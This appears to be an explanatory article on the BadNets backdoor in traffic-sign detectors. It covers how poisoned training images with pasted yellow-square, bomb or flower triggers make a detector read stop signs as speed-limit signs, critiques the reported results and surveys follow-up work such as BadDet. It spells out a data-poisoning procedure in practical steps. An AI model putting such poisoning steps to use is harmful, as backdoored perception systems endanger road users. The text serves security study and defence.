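# The stop-sign sticker backdoor in traffic-sign detectors and its survival through transfer learning

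## What is a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In a traffic-sign detector, which finds and names road signs in pictures from a car's camera, the trigger can be an ordinary yellow sticky note. A detector with that backdoor labels plain stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with the note on it as a speed-limit sign.

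In an August 2017 preprint, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University described a traffic-sign detector they had built with a backdoor. They called any network with a backdoor a BadNet. They reported that the detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, and that the trigger still did harm after they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs. A four-page version won the prize for best attack paper at a machine-learning security workshop at that year's NIPS conference, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*. The longer 2019 journal version, *BadNets* by Gu, Liu and colleagues, adds Kang Liu as an author and includes a security check of a second public library of trained networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack, but notes that Chen and colleagues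 introduced backdoors at the same time, using a trigger blended into the training images.

### Detectors, classifiers and training

A detector takes a whole street scene, draws a box around each object it finds, and labels the boxes, whereas a classifier only labels an image that already shows little besides one object. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that only detectors matter in practice for road signs, because a car needs to label close-ups of signs only as the last step of finding them in a scene.

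Detectors are also harder to score, because the box counts as well as the label. The usual measure of a box is intersection over union, $A_I/A_U$, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common test accepts a box at 0.5 or above, which is fairly lenient. Boxes therefore tend to be a little off-centre, and the labelling step has to handle a sign (and anything stuck to it) in a slightly different position each time.

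Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a standard detector made up of three networks. The first turns the image into a map of visual features, the second proposes boxes that might contain something of interest, and the third labels each box as a type of sign or as no sign. The first two consist of convolutional layers and the third of fully connected layers.

Every layer does much the same arithmetic. It takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function:

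$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The numbers $a_i$ are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, called neurons. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every activation in the layer before. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input only from a small patch of the layer before, and groups of neurons share one set of weights, called a filter. A filter that responds to a red edge therefore responds to it anywhere in the picture. Early convolutional layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. The fully connected layers at the end use the shapes to compute a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

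Nobody writes the weights in by hand in ordinary training. The trainer supplies images $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, and an algorithm searches for the weights and constants, together written $\Theta$, that make the network's answers differ least from the labels. With $F_\Theta$ for the network and $L$ for the measure of difference, called the loss, an honest trainer looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

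Nothing in this formula checks whether a label is true.

### Poisoned examples and how to measure their effect

An attacker can exploit that gap through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the network learns. Suppose an attacker copies some photographs of stop signs, digitally adds a small yellow square to each copy, changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and puts the copies into the training set. The original photographs stay in the set with their correct labels. The set now contains two groups of nearly identical images with different labels, and only the yellow square reliably separates them, so weights that respond to the square give a lower loss than weights that ignore it.

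The pasted square is a digital trigger, while a real note photographed on a sign is a physical trigger. A network trained on pasted squares may not respond to a real note in the same way. The backdoor in the example is targeted because the attacker chose which wrong label the network should give. In a random-target backdoor, the attacker gives each triggered sign any incorrect label, aiming only to make the network wrong. Attacks of this kind usually use false labels, but they don't have to. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" poisoning from "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker alters the images but keeps the true labels.

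Researchers measure a backdoor attack with two numbers, both of which the attacker wants to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network labels correctly. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs to which the network gives the attacker's target label. If a detector correctly labels 900 of 1,000 plain signs, its clean accuracy is 90%. If it mistakes 180 of 200 stop signs with yellow notes for speed-limit signs, the attacker's target, the attack success rate is 90%.

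That definition does not apply to a random-target backdoor, which has no target label. For that attack, Gu and colleagues report accuracy on triggered images, and a low figure means the attack succeeded. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they count errors against the attacker's false labels, so a low error rate on triggered images also means the attack succeeded. It helps to check which convention a table follows before comparing it with another.

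### The attacker's two conditions

A user who pays someone else to train a detector may not fully trust the trainer, so the user keeps back some labelled photographs and accepts the detector only if it is accurate enough on them. A malicious trainer must therefore produce a network that reaches the required accuracy on those photographs but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever the trigger is present.

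In the notation of Gu and colleagues, $D_{valid}$ is the user's held-out set, $a^*$ the accuracy that the user demands, and $\Theta^{adv}$ the weights that the attacker returns. The first condition is

$$A(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

where $A$ stands for accuracy. For the second, let $P(x)$ equal 1 if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $l(x)$ be the label that the attacker wants. Then

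$$\forall x : P(x)=1, \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

In the running example, $P(x)=1$ for a stop sign with a yellow note, and $l(x)$ is "speed limit". The definition compares the backdoored network's output with that of the honest network $\Theta^*$ rather than with the true label, so an ordinary mistake doesn't count as the attacker's work. The condition must also hold for *every* triggered image. No experiment achieves this, and the attack success rate measures how close an experiment comes.

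The attacker can choose only the network's weights, a restriction the formulas leave implicit. The user specifies the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. It would be easy to build a backdoor by adding a second network that detects yellow notes and overrides the first, but the user would notice the extra parts. The backdoor therefore has to fit entirely into the weights of the architecture the user specified.

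Checking accuracy on held-out photographs, known as validation, tests the first condition and says next to nothing about the second. The score depends only on the labels that the network gives to the images in $D_{valid}$. If none of those shows a stop sign with a yellow note, the network's response to the note does not enter into the calculation. Collecting more photographs of the same kind barely helps: if one image in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, a wrong answer on it would lower accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. (Cruder poisoning, which spoils the network on all inputs, usually does show up in ordinary performance figures, as NIST points out.)

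The digit experiments show that a backdoor can leave a network's accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger and ran 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of a true digit and the wrong digit the network was trained to report. The backdoored networks got between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean digits wrong, compared with 0.5% for a network without the backdoor. On digits with the pixel, the least successful attack failed 0.09% of the time.

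A user who guessed the trigger could expose the backdoor by testing it. But the user has no reason to think of a yellow square in particular, and Gu and colleagues got similar results on stop signs with small pictures of a bomb and a flower. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that random spot checks miss behaviour on rare inputs, and they prove a much stronger result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that someone who can only query the model and lacks a secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Their construction uses digital signatures rather than poisoned photographs, so the theorem does not cover the yellow-square backdoor. They think backdoors made by data poisoning probably would not stay hidden from someone with full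 access to the network.

### Two ways to end up with a BadNet

Gu and colleagues consider two ways a user can end up with a backdoored network. In the first, the user outsources the entire training job, for instance to a cloud service. The attacker can add falsely labelled images, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights directly. Only the architecture and the held-out photographs are outside the attacker's control. The user then runs the network exactly as it arrives, so the car receives the wrong label that the attacker trained the network to give.

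The attack needs only a little of this freedom. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, and in some of the digit-recognition runs they also had to adjust the training settings. Li and colleagues note that the same method can also backdoor a model that users train themselves on a poisoned dataset from the internet. In that case, the attacker controls only the data, and the user has a chance to clean it before training.

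The second route is transfer learning, in which a developer builds a network for a new task by retraining part or all of one that somebody trained for another task. The reused network is called the teacher model, and the new one is called the student model. Developers do this because it takes less computing time and fewer images. They may continue training all the weights from their current values (fine-tuning), or leave some layers unchanged (frozen layers) and retrain the rest. A common method for images is to freeze the convolutional layers, on the theory that the edges and shapes they detect are useful for any task, and train new fully connected layers from scratch.

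Here the attacker publishes a backdoored teacher in an online repository and waits. Gu and colleagues set three goals for this case. The teacher must be accurate on its original task, or nobody will want it. The student must be accurate on the new task. And for every image in the new task that contains the trigger, the student must give a different answer from a student built on an honest teacher:

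$$F^{tl}_{\Theta^{adv,tl}}(x) \neq F^{tl}_{\Theta^{*,tl}}(x)$$

The superscript $tl$ marks the result of transfer learning. The condition no longer includes the label $l(x)$ because the user has replaced the layers that turned a yellow note into "speed limit", and the new task may not even have a speed-limit class. The attacker therefore settles for any wrong answer, and relies on the frozen layers to cause it. If these layers contain backdoor neurons, units that are active when the note is present and nearly silent otherwise, those neurons will still respond to the note in the student. The new layers, trained only on clean signs, then receive a signal they never had to handle in training.

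Li and colleagues rank using a third party's model as the case in which attackers have the most control, since they determine the data, the training and the model itself. Gu and colleagues call the transfer attack harder, because the attacker controls only part of the training. Both are right, but about different stages, since the attacker has full control until the user downloads the model and none afterwards. Formally, full outsourcing is the special case of the transfer attack in which the new task is the same as the old one and the user skips the retraining.

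### Stickers computed to fool an honest network

A sticker can also mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a paper that Gu and colleagues cite as Evtimov et al., took honestly trained sign classifiers and computed black and white stickers that caused them to mislabel a real stop sign. Leaving out a term that penalises colours a printer can't reproduce, they solved

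$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the sign's colours, and the mask $M_x$ confines it to sticker-shaped areas. The first term keeps the change small. The second averages the loss $J$ for the attacker's chosen wrong label $y^*$ over many photographs $x_i$, taken from different distances and angles, with $T_i$ fitting the sticker to each view. This attack searches for a sticker while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the sticker first and then searches for weights that respond to it.

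One set of computed stickers produced the label "Speed Limit 45" in every lab photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier had labelled the plain sign correctly under the same conditions, which the usual definition of attack success rate does not require. But they had full access to the classifier's weights, and they cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos, both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. But *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) started from the same algorithm, found its stickers insufficient for detectors, and developed stronger versions that caused a detector to miss a real stop sign.

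Gu and colleagues call backdoors the more powerful attack because the attacker can choose any sticker and every pattern they tried worked. That holds for an attacker with access to the training or to the file the user downloads. If the detector comes from a clean source, a yellow note only covers part of the sign, whereas a computed sticker requires no access to the training.

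## How was the stop-sign backdoor made, and how well did it work?

Gu and colleagues built their backdoor using an unmodified Faster R-CNN detector and a public collection of photographs of American road signs.

### The detector

Earlier detectors used a separate, slow step to propose boxes that might contain an object. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues replaced that step with a small network that uses the same feature map as the network that labels the boxes, so proposing boxes takes almost no extra computing time.

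The shared part of the 2017 sign detector has five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. Four steps each halve the width and height of the map, so neighbouring positions in the final map are 16 pixels apart in the image. A 640 by 480 pixel frame, fed in at that size, becomes a grid of about 40 by 30 positions with 256 numbers at each. The numbers at each position depend on a patch of the image 139 pixels wide, so one position can carry information about both a whole sign and a small sticker at the bottom of it.

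The region-proposal network scores nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position on this grid. For each box it computes two scores (object and background) and four corrections that shift and stretch the box to fit, so the published architecture has 18 score outputs and 36 correction outputs per position. A 40 by 30 grid yields 10,800 candidate boxes. Most are near-duplicates or contain only road and sky, and the detector keeps the best few hundred.

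For each remaining box, the classification head shrinks the matching piece of the feature map to 6 by 6 positions, whatever the size of the box. The resulting 9,216 numbers pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. A last layer computes the class probabilities and a final correction to the box. Going by the layer sizes, the two fully connected layers hold more than 54 million weights, compared with fewer than 4 million in the five shared layers.

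An attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign needs most of the detector to keep working. The detector still has to find the sign and draw an accurate box around it, and only the class probabilities should change. The head receives only the shared feature map, so the sticker has to affect that map, and Gu and colleagues did find backdoor neurons in the fifth layer.

### The signs

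Gu and colleagues trained on 8,612 images with labelled boxes. They cite *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014), which used and extended a collection from the University of California San Diego. The 2014 paper lists 6,610 images in the original collection and 1,445 in the extension, or 8,055 in total. Gu and colleagues don't explain why their count is higher.

The original images are video frames from several cameras. UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 types of sign, ranging from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. Gu and colleagues reduced these to the three classes that Møgelmose and colleagues had tested: stop signs, warning signs (the yellow diamonds) and speed-limit signs. Because all speed limits share one class, the backdoored detector's output contains no speed when it labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A car's software would have to read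 the number from the sign in a further step, and a stop sign has no number on it.

The detector has only three classes, and a stop sign is easy to tell from the other two because it is a red octagon, while they are yellow diamonds and white rectangles. That makes the backdoor more impressive in one way, since a small sticker has to outweigh the shape, the colour and the word STOP. But a working car faces a much harder choice, and the experiment does not show how well the backdoor would work in a detector that must separate 47 types.

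Speed-limit signs were hard to detect even before the 2017 experiment. Møgelmose and colleagues tested an older detector, without a neural network, that found 93.6% of stop signs and 89.2% of warning signs but only 47.7% of speed-limit signs, with 1.64 false alarms per frame. They attributed this poor result to the signs' plain shape and lack of colour. Faster R-CNN did far better on speed-limit signs in the 2017 experiment, at 88.3%, although the two studies used different test images and probably different scoring.

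Only 3,156 of the 7,855 labelled signs in the original collection appear in colour frames, and the rest are in black and white. Møgelmose and colleagues trained only on the colour frames. Gu and colleagues don't mention the grey frames. If they kept them, a yellow square pasted into one would be the only colour in the picture, a much easier cue than a real note on a real sign.

### Pasting the stickers

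The procedure is simple enough to follow on one image. The numbers below are invented but fall within the collection's range.

Suppose a 640-by-480-pixel frame shows a stop sign, and the labelled box around the sign is 60 pixels square, with its top left corner 400 pixels from the left edge of the frame and 150 from the top. A standard Post-it is 3 inches wide and a common American stop sign is 30 inches wide, so the sticker should be a tenth as wide as the sign, or 6 pixels. A program copies the frame and paints a yellow square near the bottom of the sign, over columns 427 to 432 and rows 200 to 205. It keeps the box's coordinates, changes the label to "speed limit", and adds the copy to the training set alongside the original frame.

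The two frames differ in 36 pixels out of 307,200. If the car is closer and the box is 120 pixels wide, the program scales the sticker to 12 pixels, so it always covers about 1% of the box. (The smallest signs in the collection, 6 pixels across, would need a sticker smaller than one pixel.)

Training strongly favours a network that responds to those 36 pixels. Ignoring box corrections, the loss on one sign is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the label in the training set. A network that ignores the sticker might give both frames a 90% probability of "stop" and 5% of "speed limit". Its loss would be 0.1 on the original and 3.0 on the copy, which is labelled "speed limit". If every stop sign in the set had such a copy, a network that ignored stickers could do no better than give each label 50%. Its loss would be 0.69 on every stop sign, and it would be close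 to useless on plain ones. A network that responds to the yellow square can reduce both losses to about 0.1.

Gu and colleagues did not account for the angle of the sign, because the labels don't record it. From 45 degrees to one side, the 60-pixel sign would shrink to about 42 pixels wide but stay 60 high. A real note on it would shrink to roughly 4 by 6 pixels, while a pasted square stays square. Such views are not rare, and Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, point out that viewing angle can distort signs significantly. Gu and colleagues also describe no adjustment for light, shadow or blur, so a pasted square may well be too bright and too sharp for a dim or shaky frame.

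They also don't report what share of the sign images they poisoned, saying only that they used the same strategy as for handwritten digits. For the digits, they picked a fraction $p$ of the training images at random and added a poisoned copy of each, so poisoned copies made up $p/(1+p)$ of the enlarged set. They tried shares of 10%, 33% and 50%. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse on clean digits, and 10% was already enough.

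The missing number of poisoned images matters most for judging who could carry out the attack. Someone who controls the whole training process can poison half the set without anyone noticing. Someone who can only add images to a public collection of 8,612 would have to add roughly 950 for poisoned images to make up 10% of the enlarged set. The sign experiment doesn't show whether a few dozen would be enough.

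Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained the detectors in the ordinary way, according to the notes to their published code, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continuing training on the road signs. They made six backdoored detectors, one for each combination of three stickers (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower) and two attacks (targeted and random-target). The paper gives results for four of them, the three targeted ones and the random-target one with the yellow square.

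### From "stop" to "speed limit"

The table gives percentages from Gu and colleagues for the targeted attack.

| Test images | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Plain speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Plain warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
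| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limit | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked. Each detector classified stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs slightly more often than it classified plain stop signs correctly. Gu and colleagues don't break down the results for the other 6% to 10% of stickered signs. The detectors may have correctly identified some as stop signs and missed others altogether, which would be no better than misreading them for a car approaching a junction.

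The last row lacks a figure for the honest network, so a reader can't be sure that the backdoor, rather than the sticker alone, caused the errors. The random-target experiment gives a partial answer, because the honest network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them and so can't have read more than 18.7% as speed-limit signs. The true figure is probably far lower, since Gu and colleagues put it below 1.5% in a later rerun.

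The attacker also needs the detector to stay accurate on clean images. In their introduction, Gu and colleagues say that accuracy drops by less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square, where average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, and for the flower, where it rose by 0.2 points, but not for the bomb, where it fell by 2.9 points.

Accuracy was less even across classes. On speed-limit signs without stickers, it fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network backdoored with the yellow square and to 76.3% in the one backdoored with the bomb. The bomb network got nearly one in four of these signs wrong, about twice the honestly trained network's error rate. An attacker would want to avoid such errors because a user can find them without knowing about the trigger.

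The averages hide it because they aren't plain means of the three classes. For the bomb, a plain mean would be 85.4%, not the reported 87.1%. Gu and colleagues don't explain the weighting, but weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed-limit signs and 47% for warning signs reproduce every average in the table to within a tenth of a point. These are presumably each class's share of the test images. Warning signs then make up nearly half the average, and the backdoored networks labelled them slightly better than the clean network did. With the yellow square, the gain on warning signs cancelled more than half of the loss on the other two classes.

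It is not clear why accuracy fell most on speed-limit signs. In the poisoned training data, the "speed limit" label covers both white rectangles and red octagons with a sticker, which may make the class harder to learn. But this is equally true for all three stickers, and the drop ranged from 3.6 to 12 points. Gu and colleagues report one network for each sticker, so we can't tell how much the figures would vary if they trained the same network twice. They also don't give the size of the test set. If it was a fifth of the collection, it held about 400 speed-limit signs. Chance alone would then seldom produce a 12-point drop, but a 5-point drop would be less surprising.

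A user who required 88% average accuracy would accept the yellow-square and flower networks and reject the bomb network. One who checked each class separately might suspect all three, given a baseline for comparison. But the user in this scenario usually has no honestly trained detector, which is why they pay someone else to train one. They might simply conclude that speed-limit signs are difficult, as the 2014 results showed they are.

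### From any sign to any wrong label

The random-target attack covers all three classes, so each sign has two possible wrong labels. For this attack, Gu and colleagues did run a control by testing both the backdoored network and the honestly trained one on test signs with the same yellow squares pasted on.

| Test images | Honest, plain | Honest, with sticker | Backdoored, plain | Backdoored, with sticker |
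|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, % correct | 87.8 | 81.3 | 87.8 | 0.8 |
| Speed-limit signs, % correct | 88.3 | 72.6 | 83.2 | 0.8 |
| Warning signs, % correct | 91.0 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 1.9 |
| Average, % correct | 90.0 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 1.3 |

(The first figure in the first column is probably a misprint. The targeted results give 89.7% for what looks like the same honest network, and only that number fits the printed average of 90.0%.)

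In the control, a yellow square lowers the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, even though that network has no backdoor. Accuracy falls most on speed-limit signs, by almost 16 points, perhaps because a square at the bottom of the sign covers part of the number. The backdoor's effect should therefore be measured by comparing the two networks on the same stickered signs. The honestly trained network scores 82.0% and the backdoored one 1.3%, a gap of more than 80 points, which leaves little doubt that the backdoor is the cause.

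The 1.3% accuracy on stickered signs also shows that the network still recognizes the signs when the sticker is present. If the sticker merely confused the network, so that it guessed among the three classes, it would still be right about a third of the time. To be wrong on nearly every sign, it has to tell the signs apart and then avoid the correct class. The network learns to do this because stickered stop signs are labeled "speed limit" half the time, "warning" half the time, and never "stop" in training. It therefore gets the lowest loss by assigning a probability of about 50% to each wrong class and zero to the correct one.

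This reasoning assumes that the detector still finds the sign. Accuracy could also be 1.3% if the detector drew no box around stickered signs, but Gu and colleagues report that the network assigned these signs to one of the other two classes.

Average clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points, to 86.4%, a larger drop than in the targeted attack with the same yellow square. Gu and colleagues call this only marginally lower, but a user who required 88% would reject this network too.

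### Test images much like the training images

For all of these percentages, a program pasted the stickers onto both the training images and the test images. The square always has the same colour, hard edges and size relative to the sign, sits in roughly the same position, and faces the camera. The test images therefore can't show whether a network that reaches 90% is responding to real yellow notes in general or only to a flat patch of one exact yellow that no camera would record.

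The scores also count images rather than physical signs. In the original collection, the labelled frames are five video frames apart, so the same sign appears repeatedly as the car approaches it. When Møgelmose and colleagues ran their detector on video, 682 detections of stop signs came from 77 physical signs. A success rate of 90.3% over frames might mean that the backdoor fails occasionally on every sign, in which case an approaching car would get the wrong label in most frames and the correct one in a few. It might instead mean that the backdoor always works on about nine signs in ten and never on the tenth, so one stop sign in ten would be safe from the attack.

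Repeated views of the same sign can also inflate the results. If frames of one sign ended up in both the training and test sets, the network had already seen near-copies of some test images. Gu and colleagues don't say how they divided the collection. Any overlap would affect the honest and backdoored networks alike, so it would hardly weaken the comparison between them, but it would make all the figures a less reliable guide to performance on new signs.

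The 2017 paper also reports only accuracy, not false alarms. Møgelmose and colleagues reported how often their detector drew a box where there was no sign. Without that rate for the backdoored detector, we can't tell whether a backdoor for yellow squares makes it start mistaking other yellow objects in the street for speed-limit signs.

### One Post-it on one stop sign

Gu and colleagues also tested a backdoored detector on one photo from outside the dataset. They stuck a standard yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office building and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the 2019 journal version, they describe this as the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection.

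The photograph shows that a backdoor trained only on squares pasted into images can respond to real paper, in real light and through a camera that wasn't used for the training data. The sign was also new to the network, since the training images came from California and the researchers worked in Brooklyn. If the network had learned only the exact colour and edges of a pasted square, the test should have failed.

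One successful test can't show how often the attack would work. If the backdoor responded to real notes on only one sign in 20, a single try would still succeed 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard one success rules out only rates below about 5%. The 95% confidence is the probability that the network assigned to "speed limit" for this one image, so it doesn't estimate how many other signs would fool the network. Networks also often assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

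Two comparisons would have made the test much stronger. A photograph of the same sign from the same spot without the note would have shown whether the backdoored detector otherwise read it correctly. Running the existing photograph through the honest network would have shown whether the note alone caused the error. The paper reports neither. The pasted-sticker results make both of these other explanations unlikely, since each network got nearly nine in ten plain stop signs right and the honest one correctly identified most signs with yellow squares, but a single photograph could still be an exception. A footnote mentions "photographs" in the plural, but the paper gives a result for only one, without the distance or the angle.

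The journal version does not clearly separate the results for pasted squares from the result for a real Post-it. In its list of contributions, Gu and colleagues write that their networks misread stop signs with a yellow Post-it attached more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from the tests with pasted squares. They reported only one test with an actual Post-it, which succeeded. The distinction has turned out to matter. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later tested backdoored detectors on real signs in video, and *BadDet+* (2026) cites their work as evidence that detectors trained on synthetic triggers respond less well to physical ones.

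## Have others reproduced the result?

The stop-sign result has held up, though mostly in experiments that differ from the original. Gu and colleagues reran it with their own code. Other researchers applied the same kind of poisoning to other traffic-sign datasets, usually with classifiers. In 2022, a separate group put similar backdoors into detectors of everyday objects.

### The rerun with the original code

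Gu and colleagues published their code for the American signs, along with trained detectors, both clean and backdoored. The scripts download the images, add the stickers and change the labels for either the targeted or the random-target attack, and then train and test a detector. Anyone who can get the now rather old software running can test the published detectors or start again from the raw images.

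The notes to the code also include results from a new run of the targeted attack, which used a slightly different program and a slightly different split of training and test images from the paper's. The figures are percentages.

| Test images | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop signs, correct | 89.1 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Plain speed-limit signs, correct | 83.3 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
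| Plain warning signs, correct | 91.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Stop signs with sticker, read as speed limit | under 1.5 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 92.1 |

The attack worked about as well as in the original paper. The success rates for the three stickers are closer together than in the paper, and the flower now does slightly better than the bomb, so the small differences between stickers were probably noise.

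This time Gu and colleagues also ran the control missing from the paper's targeted experiment. The honest network's rate was under 1.5%, so a sticker alone explains almost none of the roughly 91% rate.

The results for plain speed-limit signs changed much more. The large drops reported in the paper nearly disappeared. The yellow-square network scored only 1.2 points below the honest one, and the other two scored 0.8 points above it. This is partly because the honest network did worse this time (83.3% instead of 88.3%), but the bomb network also improved, from 76.3% to 84.1%. A user who checked each class separately would no longer have reason to suspect the bomb network.

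This counts against the idea that stickered octagons make "speed limit" a harder class to learn, since the training data contained them both times. It also suggests that a five-point gap between two networks on a single class means little in either table, since a new split and a new training run can shift one class by five to eight points.

The claim that clean accuracy falls by less than 1% needs the same caution. In the rerun, the yellow-square network's unweighted mean accuracy across the three classes was 1.6 points below the honest network's, while the other two backdoored networks stayed within 0.1 points of the honest network. ALOSS of a couple of points at most, and often none, would describe both sets of results better, except for the bomb network in the paper.

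A rerun by the same team on the same dataset mainly checks whether the original result was due to chance. It can't reveal a flaw in the procedure itself, such as overlap between the training and test images. The notes include no new figures for the random-target attack or for real Post-its.

The instructions deal only with American signs and mention neither Swedish images nor a retraining step. A reader who follows them can rebuild the backdoored American detector, but would have to reconstruct the Swedish transfer experiment from the paper's description.

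### From street scenes to cropped signs

In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer (2019) systematically evaluated the attack on several traffic-sign datasets rather than a single American one. They describe the targeted form of the attack.

Much of the later work on sign backdoors replaced street scenes with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of cropped pictures that each show one sign from 43 types. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020), for example, tested a method for spotting backdoored networks on thousands of classifiers, trained on GTSRB and on three collections of digits and everyday objects. Training thousands of networks is feasible with small crops but would take far more computation with full detectors.

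The available data also pushed researchers towards classification. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) says that datasets like GTSRB and the American LISA collection typically have only a class label for each image, so they suit only classifiers. This is true of the German crops in GTSRB, but the original LISA frames come with bounding boxes, and the 2017 experiment depended on boxes of this kind. For American signs, the restriction therefore comes from how people prepare the data. More generally, *DETOUR* (2026) attributes the shortage of work on detectors to the need for a detector to get both the location and the label right.

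Some later work describes the original experiment inaccurately. Nuding's 2020 Vienna thesis, *Federated machine learning*, says that Gu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the American sign images, but their BadNets paper gave that figure only for handwritten digits. *BadDet*, the 2022 study of detectors discussed below, says that nobody had studied backdoors in object detection. It cites the BadNets paper as work on image recognition, although the paper's sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector.

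Success on cropped signs is a weaker test of the 2017 claim, in large part because of where the trigger is placed. The backdoors in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a defence paper whose tasks include traffic signs, are typical. According to Nuding's summary, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image, covering at most 1% of it. With 10% to 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

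That backdoor always turns the same few pixels white, so a classifier can learn to detect it from one fixed spot in the image. The detector in the 2017 experiment could not rely on a fixed spot, because signs appear anywhere in the frame and at very different sizes, and the sticker moves and grows with them. Also, the bottom right corner of a picture of a round or octagonal sign usually shows the background, so a white square there doesn't represent a sticker on the sign.

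A classifier working on cropped pictures also can't miss the sign or misplace the box, and it labels only one sign at a time. In a detector, the trigger has to affect only the sign that carries it, even if several others are in view.

The two tasks do overlap. Faster R-CNN's last stage labels a resized piece of the feature map, which is much like classifying a crop, and telling 43 types of sign apart is harder than telling three apart. So the German results support one part of the 2017 claim, that poisoned training data can tie a small pattern to a wrong label without much loss of clean accuracy. But Gu and colleagues had already shown this with digits, and other parts of the claim were more doubtful.

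### A detector that mistakes a dog for a person

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) provided a better test. It attacked Faster R-CNN, with a deeper feature network than the 2017 version, and YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and labels in a single pass instead of proposing boxes first. It trained them on two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC2007, which has 20 object classes, and COCO, which has 80. The attacker in this paper has less power than a malicious trainer because they can only publish a poisoned dataset and can't control how the victim trains on it.

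*BadDet* describes four attacks. The closest to the stop-sign case is the regional misclassification attack, which changes the label of the object that carries the trigger. Suppose a training photograph shows a dog and a chair. The attacker blends a half-transparent chessboard, 29 pixels square, into the top left corner of each object's box, then changes both labels to "person" and leaves the boxes where they are. Chan and colleagues altered 30% of the images this way. The trained detector should then draw an accurate box around a dog with a chessboard on it but label it a person.

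They count a success when the trigger changes an object's label to "person" and the detector's box has an intersection over union and a confidence both above 0.5. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of non-person objects in the clean test set, so an object that the detector misses counts as a failure. If a test set had 1,000 such objects, and the detector found 700 and labeled 630 of those "person", the rate would be 63%, although the trigger had worked on 90% of the objects found.

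They measure accuracy with mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. For each class, they rank the detector's boxes by confidence and, going down the list, track precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. Missing objects, mislabeling them or detecting ones that aren't there lowers the score.

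| | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean images | 67.2 | 36.1 | 74.8 | 53.4 |
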